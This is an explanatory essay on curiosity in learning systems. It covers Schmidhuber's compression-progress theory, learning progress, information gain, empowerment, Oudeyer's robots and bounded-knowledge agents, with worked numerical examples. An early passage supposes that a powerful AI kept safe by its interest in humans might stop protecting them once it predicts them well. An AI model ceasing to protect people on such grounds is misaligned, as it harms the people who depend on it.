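# Does a system's interest in something fade once it can predict it well?

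## What do "interest" and "predicting well" mean here?

Curiosity is the inclination to look into something when no outside reward depends on it. Developmental psychologists have studied it in children since Jean Piaget's work in the 1930s. Since about 1990, computer scientists have also tried to build it into learning programs, which otherwise learn very little where outside rewards are rare. According to several of the resulting theories, a thing holds a system's interest while the system's model of it is still improving, so interest should fall once the system predicts the thing well. This is hard to test because researchers have used "interest" for at least five different quantities, and "predicts well" can mean either that the system makes few mistakes or that more learning would not remove any of the mistakes it still makes.

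Elon Musk and others have claimed that a powerful AI would keep humans safe because it found them interesting. If a system loses interest in something once it can predict it well, such an AI might stop keeping humans safe once it got good at predicting them.

### An agent in two parts

Most of the programs in question come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number the agent receives after each step. To understand curiosity, it helps to divide the agent into two parts. The predictor, or model, uses what the agent has seen and done so far to forecast what it will observe next. The action chooser picks what to do and adjusts its later choices according to the reward that follows. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) describes roughly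 this design, with an added routine that compares the predictor before and after a bout of learning and gives the action chooser reward for the improvement.

A predictor alone has nothing like curiosity, since it fits whatever data it receives. The action chooser determines what that data is, for example by moving the agent into one room rather than another, so interest has to show up in which actions it chooses.

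Points in a game are extrinsic reward: they come from the task. Intrinsic reward is reward that a system gives itself for learning or exploring, apart from any outside task. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with two students doing the same mathematics homework, one out of interest and the other for the grade. Programs that use both kinds of reward mostly add them up with weights:

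r = α · r_int + β · r_ext

The action chooser uses the total reward, and α sets how much curiosity counts in it. A thing is interesting to such an agent if the intrinsic reward draws the agent towards it. The theories disagree about what the intrinsic reward should measure.

### Bits, and why good forecasts make short descriptions

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. More generally, an outcome to which the predictor gave probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information. That is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter, about 6.6 bits for one hundredth, and about 0.014 bits for 99%.

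"Costs" is meant literally, as storage space. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, go through the standard method, arithmetic coding, which turns any predictor into a program for shrinking files:

1. Start with the interval of numbers from 0 to 1.
2. Divide it into slices, one for each possible next symbol, with widths proportional to the predictor's probabilities.
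3. Keep the slice for the symbol that actually came, and divide that slice in the same way for the next symbol.
4. At the end of the message, store a binary number that pins down the final slice.

A message to which the predictor assigned a high probability leaves a wide final slice, which takes few binary digits to specify. The total length is the sum of the −log₂ p values, give or take a bit or two for the whole message. Anyone with the same predictor can reverse the steps and recover the original exactly.

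If a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten, a predictor that assumes it is fair needs 1 bit to encode each flip, so a record of 1,000 flips takes 1,000 bits. A predictor that has learned the bias needs 0.15 bits for each head and 3.3 for each tail, an average of 0.47 per flip, so better prediction alone shortens the same record to about 470 bits.

Any compressor can also serve as a predictor. If adding a certain letter lengthens a compressed file by one bit, the compressor has in effect given that letter a probability of one half. Engineers routinely use this equivalence. For instance, *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) calculates the compression rate for sound directly from the model's average prediction loss, without needing to build the full encoder.

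The receiver needs the predictor too, so a fair measure of "short description" includes the length of the model. In tests by Delétang and colleagues, the language model Llama 2 compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but with the model's parameters included, the total was about fourteen times the size of the original text. The model's length hardly matters for the bent coin, because that model is a single number.

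### Few mistakes, or none that learning would remove

The predictor's error on the bent coin is still 0.47 bits per flip after it has learned everything there is to know about the coin. Of the naive predictor's error of 1 bit per flip, 0.53 bits were reducible error, which further learning could remove, and the remaining 0.47 bits were irreducible error. With a fair coin, the whole bit is irreducible.

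Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more information can remove it and aleatoric if it can't. The two can look identical to the person who is uncertain. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili would put both at fifty-fifty, but only the word's meaning can be looked up (it means head). The two kinds of uncertainty often occur together. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of a coin whose bias you don't know. After a thousand flips you would be nearly certain of the bias, but the next flip would be as random as before.

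Mastery, then, means having almost no reducible error left, even if some irreducible error remains. A person can have mastered predicting a fair coin and still call half the flips wrong. A person can also have a low error rate without mastery. Someone who predicts "no solar eclipse tomorrow" every day of the year will almost never be wrong but has learned nothing about eclipses, and knowing astronomy would remove the few errors they make. So an error rate is poor evidence of whether anything remains to learn.

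Whether an error is reducible also depends on what the observer can measure and compute. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that "reducible" is ambiguous unless we specify the learner's measurements, because two classes of object that overlap heavily on one measurement may separate cleanly once the learner takes a second. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that computing power matters too. Their example is a strong pseudorandom number generator, a short program whose output no efficient observer can tell from coin flips without the secret starting value. With that value, every digit is predictable. They propose a measure of how much a given observer can learn from data, which can be roughly estimated by plotting the predictor's error during training and taking the area between the curve and its final level.

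### Five quantities that have gone by the name of interest

- Prediction error is how far the observation differs from the forecast. In bits, it is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened.
- Novelty by visit count takes no notice of the predictor. A situation that the agent has met N times earns a reward of 1/N, or something else that shrinks as N grows.
- Learning progress is the rate at which prediction error falls with experience. Schmidhuber's version, compression progress, is the number of bits saved when a better model describes the same data more briefly.
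- Information gain is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how its environment works, in bits.
- Empowerment is how much influence the agent's actions have over what happens next, also in bits. An agent that can step reliably to any of four neighbouring squares has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of it. An agent whose every action leads to the same result has none.

The labels are used less consistently than the list suggests. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, defines learning progress by the change in the agent's beliefs about its model, which is the same formula that Aubret and colleagues give for information gain. Belikov also notes that some authors use "information gain" for what an observation reveals about the present state of the world. Each throw of a fair die gives about 2.6 bits of this second kind of information by revealing which face came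 up, however many times the die is thrown, but beliefs about how the die behaves soon stop changing. Only information gain about how things work bears on whether interest ends with mastery.

Now suppose that a person hears the recording of a new song fifty times.

| Measure | Level at the fiftieth hearing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Close to zero | The recording never varies, so the listener can learn all of it |
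| Novelty by visit count | 1/50 of its starting level | Fifty hearings, whether or not the listener paid attention |
| Learning progress | Close to zero, perhaps after an early rise | Forecasts have stopped improving |
| Information gain | Close to zero | Beliefs about the song have stopped changing |
| Empowerment | As low as at the start | Listening gives no control over the notes |

Four of the five fall, for different reasons, and small changes to the example affect them differently. If the recording is replaced with a jazz trio that improvises its solos, prediction error may stay high permanently, even for a listener who has learned everything learnable about how the trio plays. The visit count depends on whether each performance counts as the same song or a new one, which the definition doesn't specify. If the listener learns to play the tune on the piano, empowerment rises as they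 master it. The number fifty is also arbitrary. *Atonal Music* describes listeners who have learned some passages of a difficult piece well enough to expect them exactly, while less familiar moments still produce errors. According to *The Pleasurable Urge to Move to Music*, learning progress in music can happen over timescales ranging from the gap between two notes to years of hearing the same song.

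*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) describes a child with two toys. One lights up whenever she presses its button, and the other flickers at random whatever she does. Once she has worked out how both behave, whether her interest has faded depends on how it is measured. If interest is information gain, it has faded for both toys, because she has almost nothing left to learn about either. If it is prediction error, it persists for the flickering toy, because she still can't predict the flickers. If it is empowerment, it persists for the toy with the button, because she can control it.

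Empowerment fits this list least well, and some would leave it off. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) say in *Empowerment* that it is not designed for exploration. It ranks situations by how much the agent can do in them once the agent knows how its immediate surroundings work. Their opening example is that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. Nothing in the definition makes that preference weaken as the owner learns more about the corkscrew.

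The measures diverge in real play too. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), adults and children played Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without being given a goal or shown a score. Information gain per episode fell as play went on, while empowerment rose steadily. Some of this is probably due to how the study calculates the two measures. It approximates information gain with the logarithm of how often a player has tried each action in each state, so repetition lowers it whether or not the player has understood anything. It also adds up empowerment over all the states of the game and treats untried actions as having unpredictable results, so the total can rise as players gain experience. The result is decent evidence that the measures diverge in practice, but much weaker evidence about which of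 them the players were following.

### Being curious about a thing and valuing it

Caring about something is different from all five quantities. Valuing something means caring whether it lasts or fares well, even when there is nothing left to learn about it. A pathologist can find a tumour fascinating and still want it gone. A widow may run back into a burning house for her wedding ring, though nothing about it surprises her.

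The formulas also separate the two. Compression progress depends on an old predictor, a new predictor and the stored record of past observations. The condition of the observed thing affects it only through the data the thing supplies. If an agent would learn more by breaking a clock open than by leaving it running, the reward for compression progress is higher for breaking it. An agent that valued the clock would need another term in its reward, one that goes down when the clock stops.

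Schmidhuber makes a similar distinction for people. If somebody loves a song because it was playing during a first kiss, he counts that pleasure as external reward, like the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day. Liking a song for its own sake can also differ from being curious about it. In *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, Madison and Schiölde (2017) played people 40 pieces of music 28 times each over about four weeks, and ratings of liking kept rising at all four levels of complexity. This result is compatible with theories on which songs become less interesting, because the listeners rated how much they liked the music. A well-learned piece takes few bits to encode, which Schmidhuber calls beauty and keeps separate from interest. The ratings also don't show whether anybody would have chosen to hear a piece again, since the experimenters set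 the schedule.

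## Why would interest follow the speed of learning rather than surprise?

In Schmidhuber's theory, a well-learned song is beautiful because it takes few bits to encode, but it is interesting only while that number is still falling. He calls such data "temporarily interesting". This definition implies that a learner gets bored with something once it has mastered it.

Schmidhuber argues against tying interest to surprise, using two imaginary agents with cameras. One stays in a dark room, where the view never changes and it can soon predict every frame. The other faces a screen of white noise, where earlier frames don't help it predict the next. Most people would find both places dull. But an agent rewarded for prediction error would watch the noise forever, because its error there stays high. An agent rewarded for low error would go to the dark room, where its error is zero. Schmidhuber (2010),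 in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, makes this second criticism of a theory by Karl Friston and colleagues, in which agents act to make their predictions come true. According to Schmidhuber, both places are boring because the agent's predictions don't improve in either.

### Beauty and how fast it grows

The formal theory starts from beauty. The beauty B of some data D, to an observer O at time t, is the negative of the number of bits that the observer needs to encode D with what it knows at that time. (The 2008 paper leaves out the minus sign, and the 2010 paper supplies it.) Interestingness I is the rate at which beauty grows, or its first derivative:

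I(D, O(t)) = ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

One of Schmidhuber's examples is his own drawing of a butterfly and a vase, built from a simple pattern of circles. Most people quickly notice that the curves fit together somehow, but few can say how. Suppose that a viewer needs 500 bits to encode the drawing at first sight and 200 after working out the circles. The drawing is interesting while its beauty rises from −500 to −200. If the viewer finds no further regularity, the drawing becomes boring, even though its beauty stays at −200, the highest it has been for that viewer.

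Surprise and the speed of learning both depend on the observer. Schmidhuber suggests that Schönberg's twelve-tone music bores many people because they can't find its structure, while listeners who have studied the method tend to like it more.

A program works in steps, so it needs a version without derivatives:

r_int(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

- h(≤t+1) is the history, meaning the record of all the agent's actions, observations and rewards up to and including step t+1.
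- p(t) is the compressor before a bout of learning, and p(t+1) is the compressor after it.
- C(p, h) is the description length: the number of bits needed to reproduce the history h using the compressor p. It includes the length of the compressor itself.
- r_int(t+1) is the intrinsic reward, in bits saved.

Schmidhuber allows other ways of comparing the two description lengths, but subtraction is the obvious one. One cycle of learning then goes like this:

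1. The action chooser picks an action, using the history so far.
2. The agent observes the result and adds it to the history.
3. A separate routine takes a copy of the history and counts the bits that the old compressor needs for it.
4. A learning algorithm works on the same copy and produces a new compressor, which it hopes is better.
5. The routine counts the bits that the new compressor needs for that copy.
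6. The action chooser receives the difference as reward, and adjusts its later choices to get more of it.

Learning the bent coin's bias shortened the record of 1,000 flips by about 530 bits, so the reward is 530 bits minus the few needed to store the bias. On the next cycle, the compressor can't shorten the record any further, so the reward is zero.

It is important to test both compressors on the same history. If the agent compared the number of bits needed to encode yesterday's data with the number needed for today's, it could earn a large reward by turning away from a screen of noise and looking at a blank wall, without having learned anything.

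The full scheme takes a lot of computation because the counts in steps 3 and 5 take longer as the history grows. The reward may therefore arrive long after the action that earned it, and the action chooser must then identify that action. The systems that Schmidhuber built in the 1990s tested their predictors only on parts of the history.

The agent can earn the reward in two ways. It can find a better description of data it already has, as a physicist does when explaining old measurements with a new law. Or it can act to get new data that it expects to learn from, for example by building a device that produces surprising but learnable data.

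An agent with this design loses interest in what it can predict well because it was built to. The idea that people work the same way is a hypothesis, and in 2008 Schmidhuber had mostly anecdotes to support it. When he learned to juggle, he saw himself grinning in the mirror each time he got better, and his small daughter grinned in the same way when she first stood up. He proposed testing the idea by asking people to predict sequences containing learnable patterns and rate how rewarding they found the task. If his theory is right, the ratings should peak when people's predictions are improving fastest, and fall to nothing when the predictions are perfect or stop improving.

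### From rewarding error to rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber started with a simpler design, a 1990 agent that earned reward in proportion to its predictor's error. He optimistically assumed that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high. As the predictor learned about a place, its errors there shrank, the reward shrank with them, and the agent moved on. So if a world has no noise and the predictor can learn all of it, interest ends once the predictor has done so, whether the agent is rewarded for error or for improvement.

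*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) gives two reasons to reward an agent for how quickly its predictions improve rather than for how large its errors are. First, if part of the world is random, the predictor never stops making mistakes there, so an agent rewarded for errors keeps earning reward for visits that teach it nothing. Researchers now call this the noisy-TV problem. Second, some parts of a world are much harder to learn than others. To learn the easy parts first, an agent needs an estimate of how much it would learn in each place, and the size of its errors doesn't provide one.

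The new rule encouraged actions that the agent expected to improve its predictor. One version had four neural networks. A world model predicted the next observation, a confidence network predicted how wrong the world model would be, a controller chose actions, and an evaluator estimated how much reward each action would bring in the long run. The reward was the change in the confidence network's prediction after each observation.

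In an alternative version, a network learned to predict how each observation would change the world model's output. Random events sometimes raise that output and sometimes lower it, so the expected change is close to zero. A learnable event keeps changing the output in the same direction until the model has learned it.

Schmidhuber reports a test in an artificial world of 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly predictable. The world model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster when the system was rewarded for improving its predictions than when it explored at random. The result supports curiosity in general, but it isn't much evidence that rewarding improvement is better than rewarding error, because the test didn't include the 1990 design for comparison.

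The mathematical case is stronger. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that for a learner that updates its beliefs correctly,

expected surprise = information gain + noise

where surprise is prediction error in bits, and noise is the irreducible part of it. Take a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. The first flip carries 1 bit of expected surprise, of which about 0.28 bits are information about the coin and 0.72 are noise. An agent that seeks surprise is therefore seeking two things at once, and only the information runs out as the flips go on.

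Elmoznino and colleagues write learning progress for a single observation as a difference of logarithms:

r = log p_after(observation) − log p_before(observation)

Here p_before is the probability the predictor gave to the observation beforehand, and p_after is the probability it would give after learning from it. For the coin of unknown bias, a learner that sees heads on the first flip raises the probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3, which gives a reward of 0.42 bits. That is more than the 0.28 bits of information the flip provides about the coin's bias, because the learner is tested on the same observation it has just learned from. After 98 flips split evenly between heads and tails, one more flip earns only 0.014 bits. So this version of learning progress gives slightly too much reward for noise, but the excess shrinks with experience.

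Learning progress also takes a lot of computation to measure, since the predictor has to go through a round of training before anyone can tell how useful an observation was. Elmoznino and colleagues tried to avoid this step by using sequence models, which can adapt to their input without retraining. They proved that in general the prediction errors of such a model are not enough to calculate classic learning progress. The approach does work in the simpler case where the result of an action doesn't depend on what came before it.

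### One hundred symbols a day

Suppose a learner receives 100 binary symbols a day from each of three sources. The first always sends the same symbol, and the learner knows this from the start, so its prediction error is 0 bits a day. The second is a fair coin, and the error stays at 100 bits a day however long the learner watches. The third follows a hidden pattern with an occasional misprint. On the first day it looks just like the coin, with an error of 100 bits. The error then falls to 60, 20 and 2 as the learner works out the pattern, and stays at 2 on the fifth day. In the table, progress is the drop in error since the day before.

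| Day | Constant: error | Coin: error | Pattern: error | Constant: progress | Coin: progress | Pattern: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error has no preference between the coin and the pattern on the first day. From the second day on it prefers the coin, so it abandons the pattern just as it starts to learn it. An agent rewarded for progress ignores the constant and the coin, follows the pattern for three days, and on the fifth day has no reason to prefer any of the three.

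Comparing the bits needed for one day with those needed for the next is fair here because each source behaves the same way every day. The exact formula tests both compressors on the whole history and gives somewhat different numbers. After the first day's learning, the new compressor saves 40 bits on a record of 100 symbols. After the second, it saves 40 bits on each of two days, for a total of 80. After the third, it saves 18 bits on each of three days, for a total of 54, and after the fourth it saves nothing. If writing down the pattern's rule takes 30 bits, these are subtracted from the total once. The reward still ends at zero, but the same improvement earns a larger reward when it applies to a longer record, so an agent with years of data about something could get a large reward from a small discovery about it.

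The example doesn't explain how the agent knows where to look. On the first day it can't tell the coin from the pattern, so it has to try both. In an example from Schmidhuber's 2010 paper, every red box contains a new, easily learned pattern and every blue box contains noise. Each pattern stops being interesting once the agent has learned it, but the agent can also learn that red boxes contain patterns it can learn, and go on to open another one.

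### Measuring progress separately for each activity

A robot in an ordinary room doesn't get its experience sorted into three labelled sources. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) shows the problem this can cause when a robot is rewarded for reducing its prediction errors. Suppose the robot is bad at predicting what happens when it grips objects and good at predicting how a ball rolls. If it keeps a single running average of its errors, the average drops whenever it stops gripping and starts watching the ball. The robot is then rewarded for progress although it has learned nothing, and it may end up switching back and forth between the activities to repeat the drop.

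Schmidhuber's formula avoids the problem by testing two compressors on the same data. Oudeyer and colleagues avoid it by comparing only similar situations. Their robot stores its experiences and divides the space of possible situations and actions into regions, splitting a region in two when it contains too many examples. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors. Progress in a region is

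L = (mean error 15 experiences ago) − (mean error now)

where each mean covers about 25 experiences, to smooth out chance variation. "Ago" refers to experiences in that region, so time spent on other things doesn't count. The robot considers a set of possible actions, looks up the region each one belongs to, and mostly picks the action whose region has shown the most recent progress. Some of the time it acts at random.

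One experiment tested this idea on a simulated robot with two wheels, a loudspeaker and a toy that reacted to sound. The robot had to predict how far away the toy would be. One range of pitches made the toy move at random, so its distance was unpredictable. Another made it jump to the robot, which is easy to learn. A third made it stop, so that the distance depended on how the robot drove its wheels, which is learnable but harder. The robot wasn't told any of this. It began by trying all pitches equally, and after about 250 actions it concentrated on those that made the toy jump. When its error there had levelled off near zero, it moved on to the pitches that made the toy stop. It never spent long on the random ones, where its error levelled off at a high value.

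The setup matches the earlier example of the constant, the coin and the pattern, except that the robot had to find the categories by itself. The study also includes the comparison missing from the 1991 test, using a version of the robot that chose the actions with the largest expected error. That version spent its time on situations it couldn't learn. Over 100 repetitions, the robot that followed progress learned the harder task about 2.6 times as fast as one that acted at random. However, the researchers designed the robot's small world to include an unlearnable part, so the experiment shows that the method can cope with unlearnable situations but not how common they are.

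Schmidhuber has argued with Oudeyer's group about whose measure of learning progress is better. Oudeyer and colleagues object that Schmidhuber's 1991 system is sensitive to chance because it compares the predictor just before and just after a single experience. Schmidhuber answers that changes due to noise cancel out over time, and that his later versions test the predictor on the whole history. He criticises their robot for looking only one step ahead, so that it takes a small reward now over many large ones later. Oudeyer's group chose this design to make the results easier to interpret. Both sides agree that interest fades once the system has mastered something.

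The idea is still in use. Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, counts artificial curiosity as part of his work on self-improving AI. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026) describes MAGELLAN, a system built on the learning-progress hypothesis. Its agents use language models to track their skills and choose goals on which they could still improve.

### Berlyne's inverted U

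Psychologists had noticed long before 1990 that people and animals turn away from both the familiar and the bewildering. Daniel Berlyne proposed in the mid-twentieth century that novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity all prompt exploration, and that moderately novel situations are the most rewarding. If you plot interest against novelty, you get an inverted U. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* describes similar behaviour in rats. They became bored once they were used to a given level of complexity, grew curious again when a stimulus was slightly more complex, and avoided one that was far too complex.

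Schmidhuber considers these ideas too informal to build an agent from, because they don't include a way to measure novelty or locate the peak. If interest follows learning progress, that would explain the hump without our having to assume it. A learner has little left to learn from something too familiar and can't yet make progress on something too strange, so progress is usually fastest in between. Oudeyer and colleagues say their robot avoids both extremes as a side effect of seeking progress.

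The two accounts make different predictions about something that stays moderately unpredictable. Once a learner knows the bent coin's bias, 100 flips take 47 bits to encode, about halfway between the constant coin and the fair coin. If people were drawn to a medium amount of unpredictability, the bent coin should hold their interest indefinitely. According to the progress theory, it should hold their interest for perhaps a few dozen flips. Some early writers on aesthetics proposed an ideal ratio of expected to unexpected information in a work of art, but Schmidhuber denies that one exists. Berlyne's version is harder to distinguish from the progress theory because novelty wears off. The rat results don't distinguish them either, because a rat that gets bored at a constant level of complexity may have finished learning or may have got used to it.

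### Stuck or finished?

An agent of this kind gets no reward when its predictions stop improving, so it loses interest. It may have mastered the subject, or it may have reached a plateau where further learning could still reduce some of the remaining error.

A fourth source could send the binary digits of π, 100 a day. A learner that looks for statistical regularities will do no better than with the fair coin, so it will need 100 bits to record each day's digits, however long it tries. But a very short program generates all of them. If the learner gained the ability to search through programs and found that one, it would need almost no bits to record the digits, and a source that had been dull for years would briefly become the most interesting of the four.

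| Why predictions have stopped improving | Example | What would start progress again |
|---|---|---|
| There is no error left | The constant | Nothing |
| Only noise is left | The fair coin | Nothing |
| The learner can't represent or find the rule | The digits of π | A better learning method or more computing power |
| The learner can't measure what matters | A robot bouncing off a wall | Better sensors |
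| The learner has too little data, or has sorted it badly | The toy robot's early regions | More experience |

The example of the robot and the wall comes from Oudeyer and colleagues. The bounce obeys ordinary mechanics, but to predict it the robot would need to know the physical properties of its body and the wall much more exactly than it can. In their toy experiment, the robot at first sorted its experience badly. It put the random pitch and the pitch that stopped the toy into the same region, where the average error was rising, so the learnable task was hidden in what looked like noise. The robot discovered the task only because its occasional random actions produced enough examples to split the region again. The error for the stopped toy then began to fall.

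Without those random actions, it might have taken much longer. An agent that has lost interest in something stops collecting data about it, so it is unlikely to find out that it was wrong to stop. Schmidhuber (2006), in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, writes that babies and scientists lose interest in things they predict will stay unpredictable "despite some effort", but their prediction can be wrong.

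In some subjects, a learner can master one kind of prediction but be unable to improve at another. Finzi and colleagues note that an observer of a chaotic system can't predict its exact state far ahead, but can still learn how often each kind of state occurs. Similarly, a forecaster who knows a city's climate perfectly, but can't say whether it will rain in six weeks, has nothing left to learn about the climate and may be unable to get better at predicting the rain with any available computer.

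The agent's interest also depends on the period over which it measures progress. Suppose that, in the hidden pattern example, the learner compares the number of bits it needs today with the number it needed four days ago instead of yesterday. On the fifth day it still registers 98 bits of progress, although it finished learning the day before, and its interest doesn't reach zero until the eighth day. With a short window, daily variation can hide slow learning. Schmidhuber also points out that an agent tested only on recent data may not notice when it gets worse at something it learned long ago. It could then forget a pattern, learn it again and be rewarded twice, which the full formula would prevent by subtracting from its reward when it forgets.

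A learner can stay a little interested in a pattern after its predictions stop improving if it is still learning to compute them faster. One of Schmidhuber's measures of description length adds the logarithm of the compressor's running time, so halving that time counts as much as saving one bit. A learner that already predicts a pattern as well as possible, and then cuts the work from a million steps to a thousand, gets a reward of about 10 bits. But each further bit requires halving the time again, so this reward eventually runs out too.

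Nobody can tell from a flat learning curve whether there is nothing left to learn or progress has only stalled, and there is no general method for finding the shortest description of a set of data. Newton's law of gravity compressed many observations of falling and orbiting bodies, and no one improved on it for centuries. General relativity then saved more bits by explaining deviations that Newton's law had left over. Similarly, the 2 bits a day that remain in the hidden pattern may be misprints, or they may follow a rule that hasn't been found yet.

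An agent can estimate its chances of further progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, prove that the expected progress from some data depends exponentially on how recent the last breakthrough was. A long stretch without progress is therefore a sensible reason to move on, though it doesn't prove that there is nothing left to learn. How good a reason it is depends on the agent's prior, its starting assumption about which explanations are likely. One of the priors they compare predicts quadratically more discovery than another from the same record, so two agents with the same experience could reasonably disagree about whether to continue.

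An agent that stops making progress on a subject can also try to remove what is holding it back. According to *Artificial Agency Program* (2026), an agent whose progress is limited by its senses, memory or computing power should prefer whatever relieves the worst of these limits, if the resources required are acceptable. Such an agent might get more reward from acquiring a better sensor than from moving on to an easier subject, and the new sensor could make the old subject interesting again.

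## Is there only a limited amount to learn about a thing?

A flat learning curve doesn't show whether a learner has finished or got stuck. But some idealised agents have a limit on how much they can expect to learn in total, and they could in principle calculate it before observing anything. Such an agent starts with a list of the ways its world might be and a probability for each. It learns by narrowing down the list, so if its initial uncertainty is finite, it will find less and less to learn.

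### Agents built only to learn

These agents are based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a maximally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every environment a computer program could simulate and picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, kept this approach but removed the outside reward. The resulting agent's only goal is to explore its world completely. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, then designed a version for worlds that involve chance.

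Each entry on the agent's list is a hypothesis, ν (the Greek letter nu), about how the whole environment works. It assigns a probability to every possible next observation, based on what has happened so far and what the agent does next. The agent's belief in ν is also a probability, w(ν). After each observation, the agent applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each w(ν) by the probability that ν assigned to that observation, then rescaling all its beliefs to add up to 1.

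Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or bent, and that a bent coin would land heads nine times in ten. After one flip, the agent's belief that the coin is bent rises from 50% to 64% if the coin lands heads, or falls to 17% if it lands tails.

The reward for the flip is the information gain, which measures how far the beliefs have moved. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, define it like this:

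IG = Σ_ν w_new(ν) · log₂( w_new(ν) / w_old(ν) )

- w_old(ν) is the agent's belief in hypothesis ν before the observation, and w_new(ν) is its belief afterwards.
- log₂( w_new(ν) / w_old(ν) ) counts how many times that belief has doubled. It is 1 if the belief doubled, −1 if it halved and 0 if it stayed the same.
- Σ_ν means adding up the results for every hypothesis on the list. Multiplying each one by w_new(ν) makes the sum an average, weighted by the new beliefs.

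Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new beliefs from the old. It is never negative, and is zero only if the observation left the beliefs unchanged. For the coin above, heads gives 0.06 bits and tails gives 0.35. Tails is more informative because the bent coin would rarely produce it.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) defines the gain slightly differently, as the drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. Entropy measures the agent's uncertainty in bits, and is the average of log₂(1/w(ν)), weighted by w(ν). The two definitions agree on average but can differ for a single observation. If new evidence reduces an agent's confidence in something from 99% to 50%, the KL formula gives a gain of 2.3 bits, but the entropy formula gives a gain of −0.9 bits because the agent has become more uncertain.

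### Why the total is limited

However long the agent goes on learning, its total expected gain can't exceed the entropy of its starting beliefs. Cohen and colleagues include a proof of this as part of a longer argument. In plain steps, it goes like this:

1. Imagine that a lottery decides which hypothesis is true, and that each ν wins with its starting probability, w₀(ν). What the agent expects is an average over this lottery.
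2. Call the winner's probability after one observation w₁(ν), after two observations w₂(ν), and so on. After the first observation, w₁ gives the chance that each hypothesis was the winner. The formula for information gain weights the hypotheses by exactly these chances, so the expected gain from the first observation is the average of log₂(w₁/w₀) for the winner. The same goes for every later observation.
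3. Add up n observations. The sum log₂(w₁/w₀) + log₂(w₂/w₁) + … + log₂(wₙ/wₙ₋₁) equals log₂(wₙ/w₀), because everything in between cancels.
4. No probability can be more than 1, so this total is at most log₂(1/w₀).
5. The average of log₂(1/w₀(ν)) over the lottery is the entropy of the starting beliefs.

The proof works for any number of observations and any way of choosing actions. It also means the gains must shrink. If the starting entropy is 20 bits, at most 2,000 steps can have an expected gain of 0.01 bits or more. The hypotheses cover the whole environment, so the limit for any one thing in it is the same or lower.

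This limit is an average over the agent's own beliefs, so the agent may actually learn more. Suppose it starts out 99% sure of one hypothesis and gives the only alternative 1%. Its entropy is just 0.08 bits, but if it finds out that the alternative is true, it gains 6.6 bits. The expected gain in the real world is still limited to the starting entropy divided by the starting probability of the true hypothesis, which is about 8 bits here. So an agent that gave the truth very little credence at the start could have far more to learn than it expects, but not an infinite amount.

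### Eight drawers and a coin

Suppose a key is in one of eight drawers, and the agent considers them all equally likely. Its starting entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. It asks whether the key is in the top four drawers and gets a reliable answer. Its probabilities for four drawers double and the other four drop to zero, so it gains 1 bit. Two more questions that each rule out half the remaining drawers give it the other 2 bits. It then knows where the key is, and asking again would give it no more information.

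If it opens the drawers one at a time instead, the first one has an expected gain of only 0.54 bits, and it takes more than four openings on average to locate the key. The total is still 3 bits, so a worse method makes the interest last longer without adding to it. Unreliable answers also prolong the interest. If one answer in ten is wrong, the first question yields 0.53 bits, and later gains shrink towards zero without reaching it.

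The proof gives no limit for a coin of unknown bias. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, no finite number of bits can specify the exact value, so the starting entropy is infinite. The total expected gain after n flips is about ½ log₂ n − 0.6 bits, which grows without limit, but the next flip is expected to yield only about 0.72/n bits.

| Flips so far | Total expected gain (bits) | Expected gain from the next flip (bits) |
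|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.23 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 2.74 | 0.0070 |
| 10,000 | 6.04 | 0.000072 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.36 | 0.00000072 |

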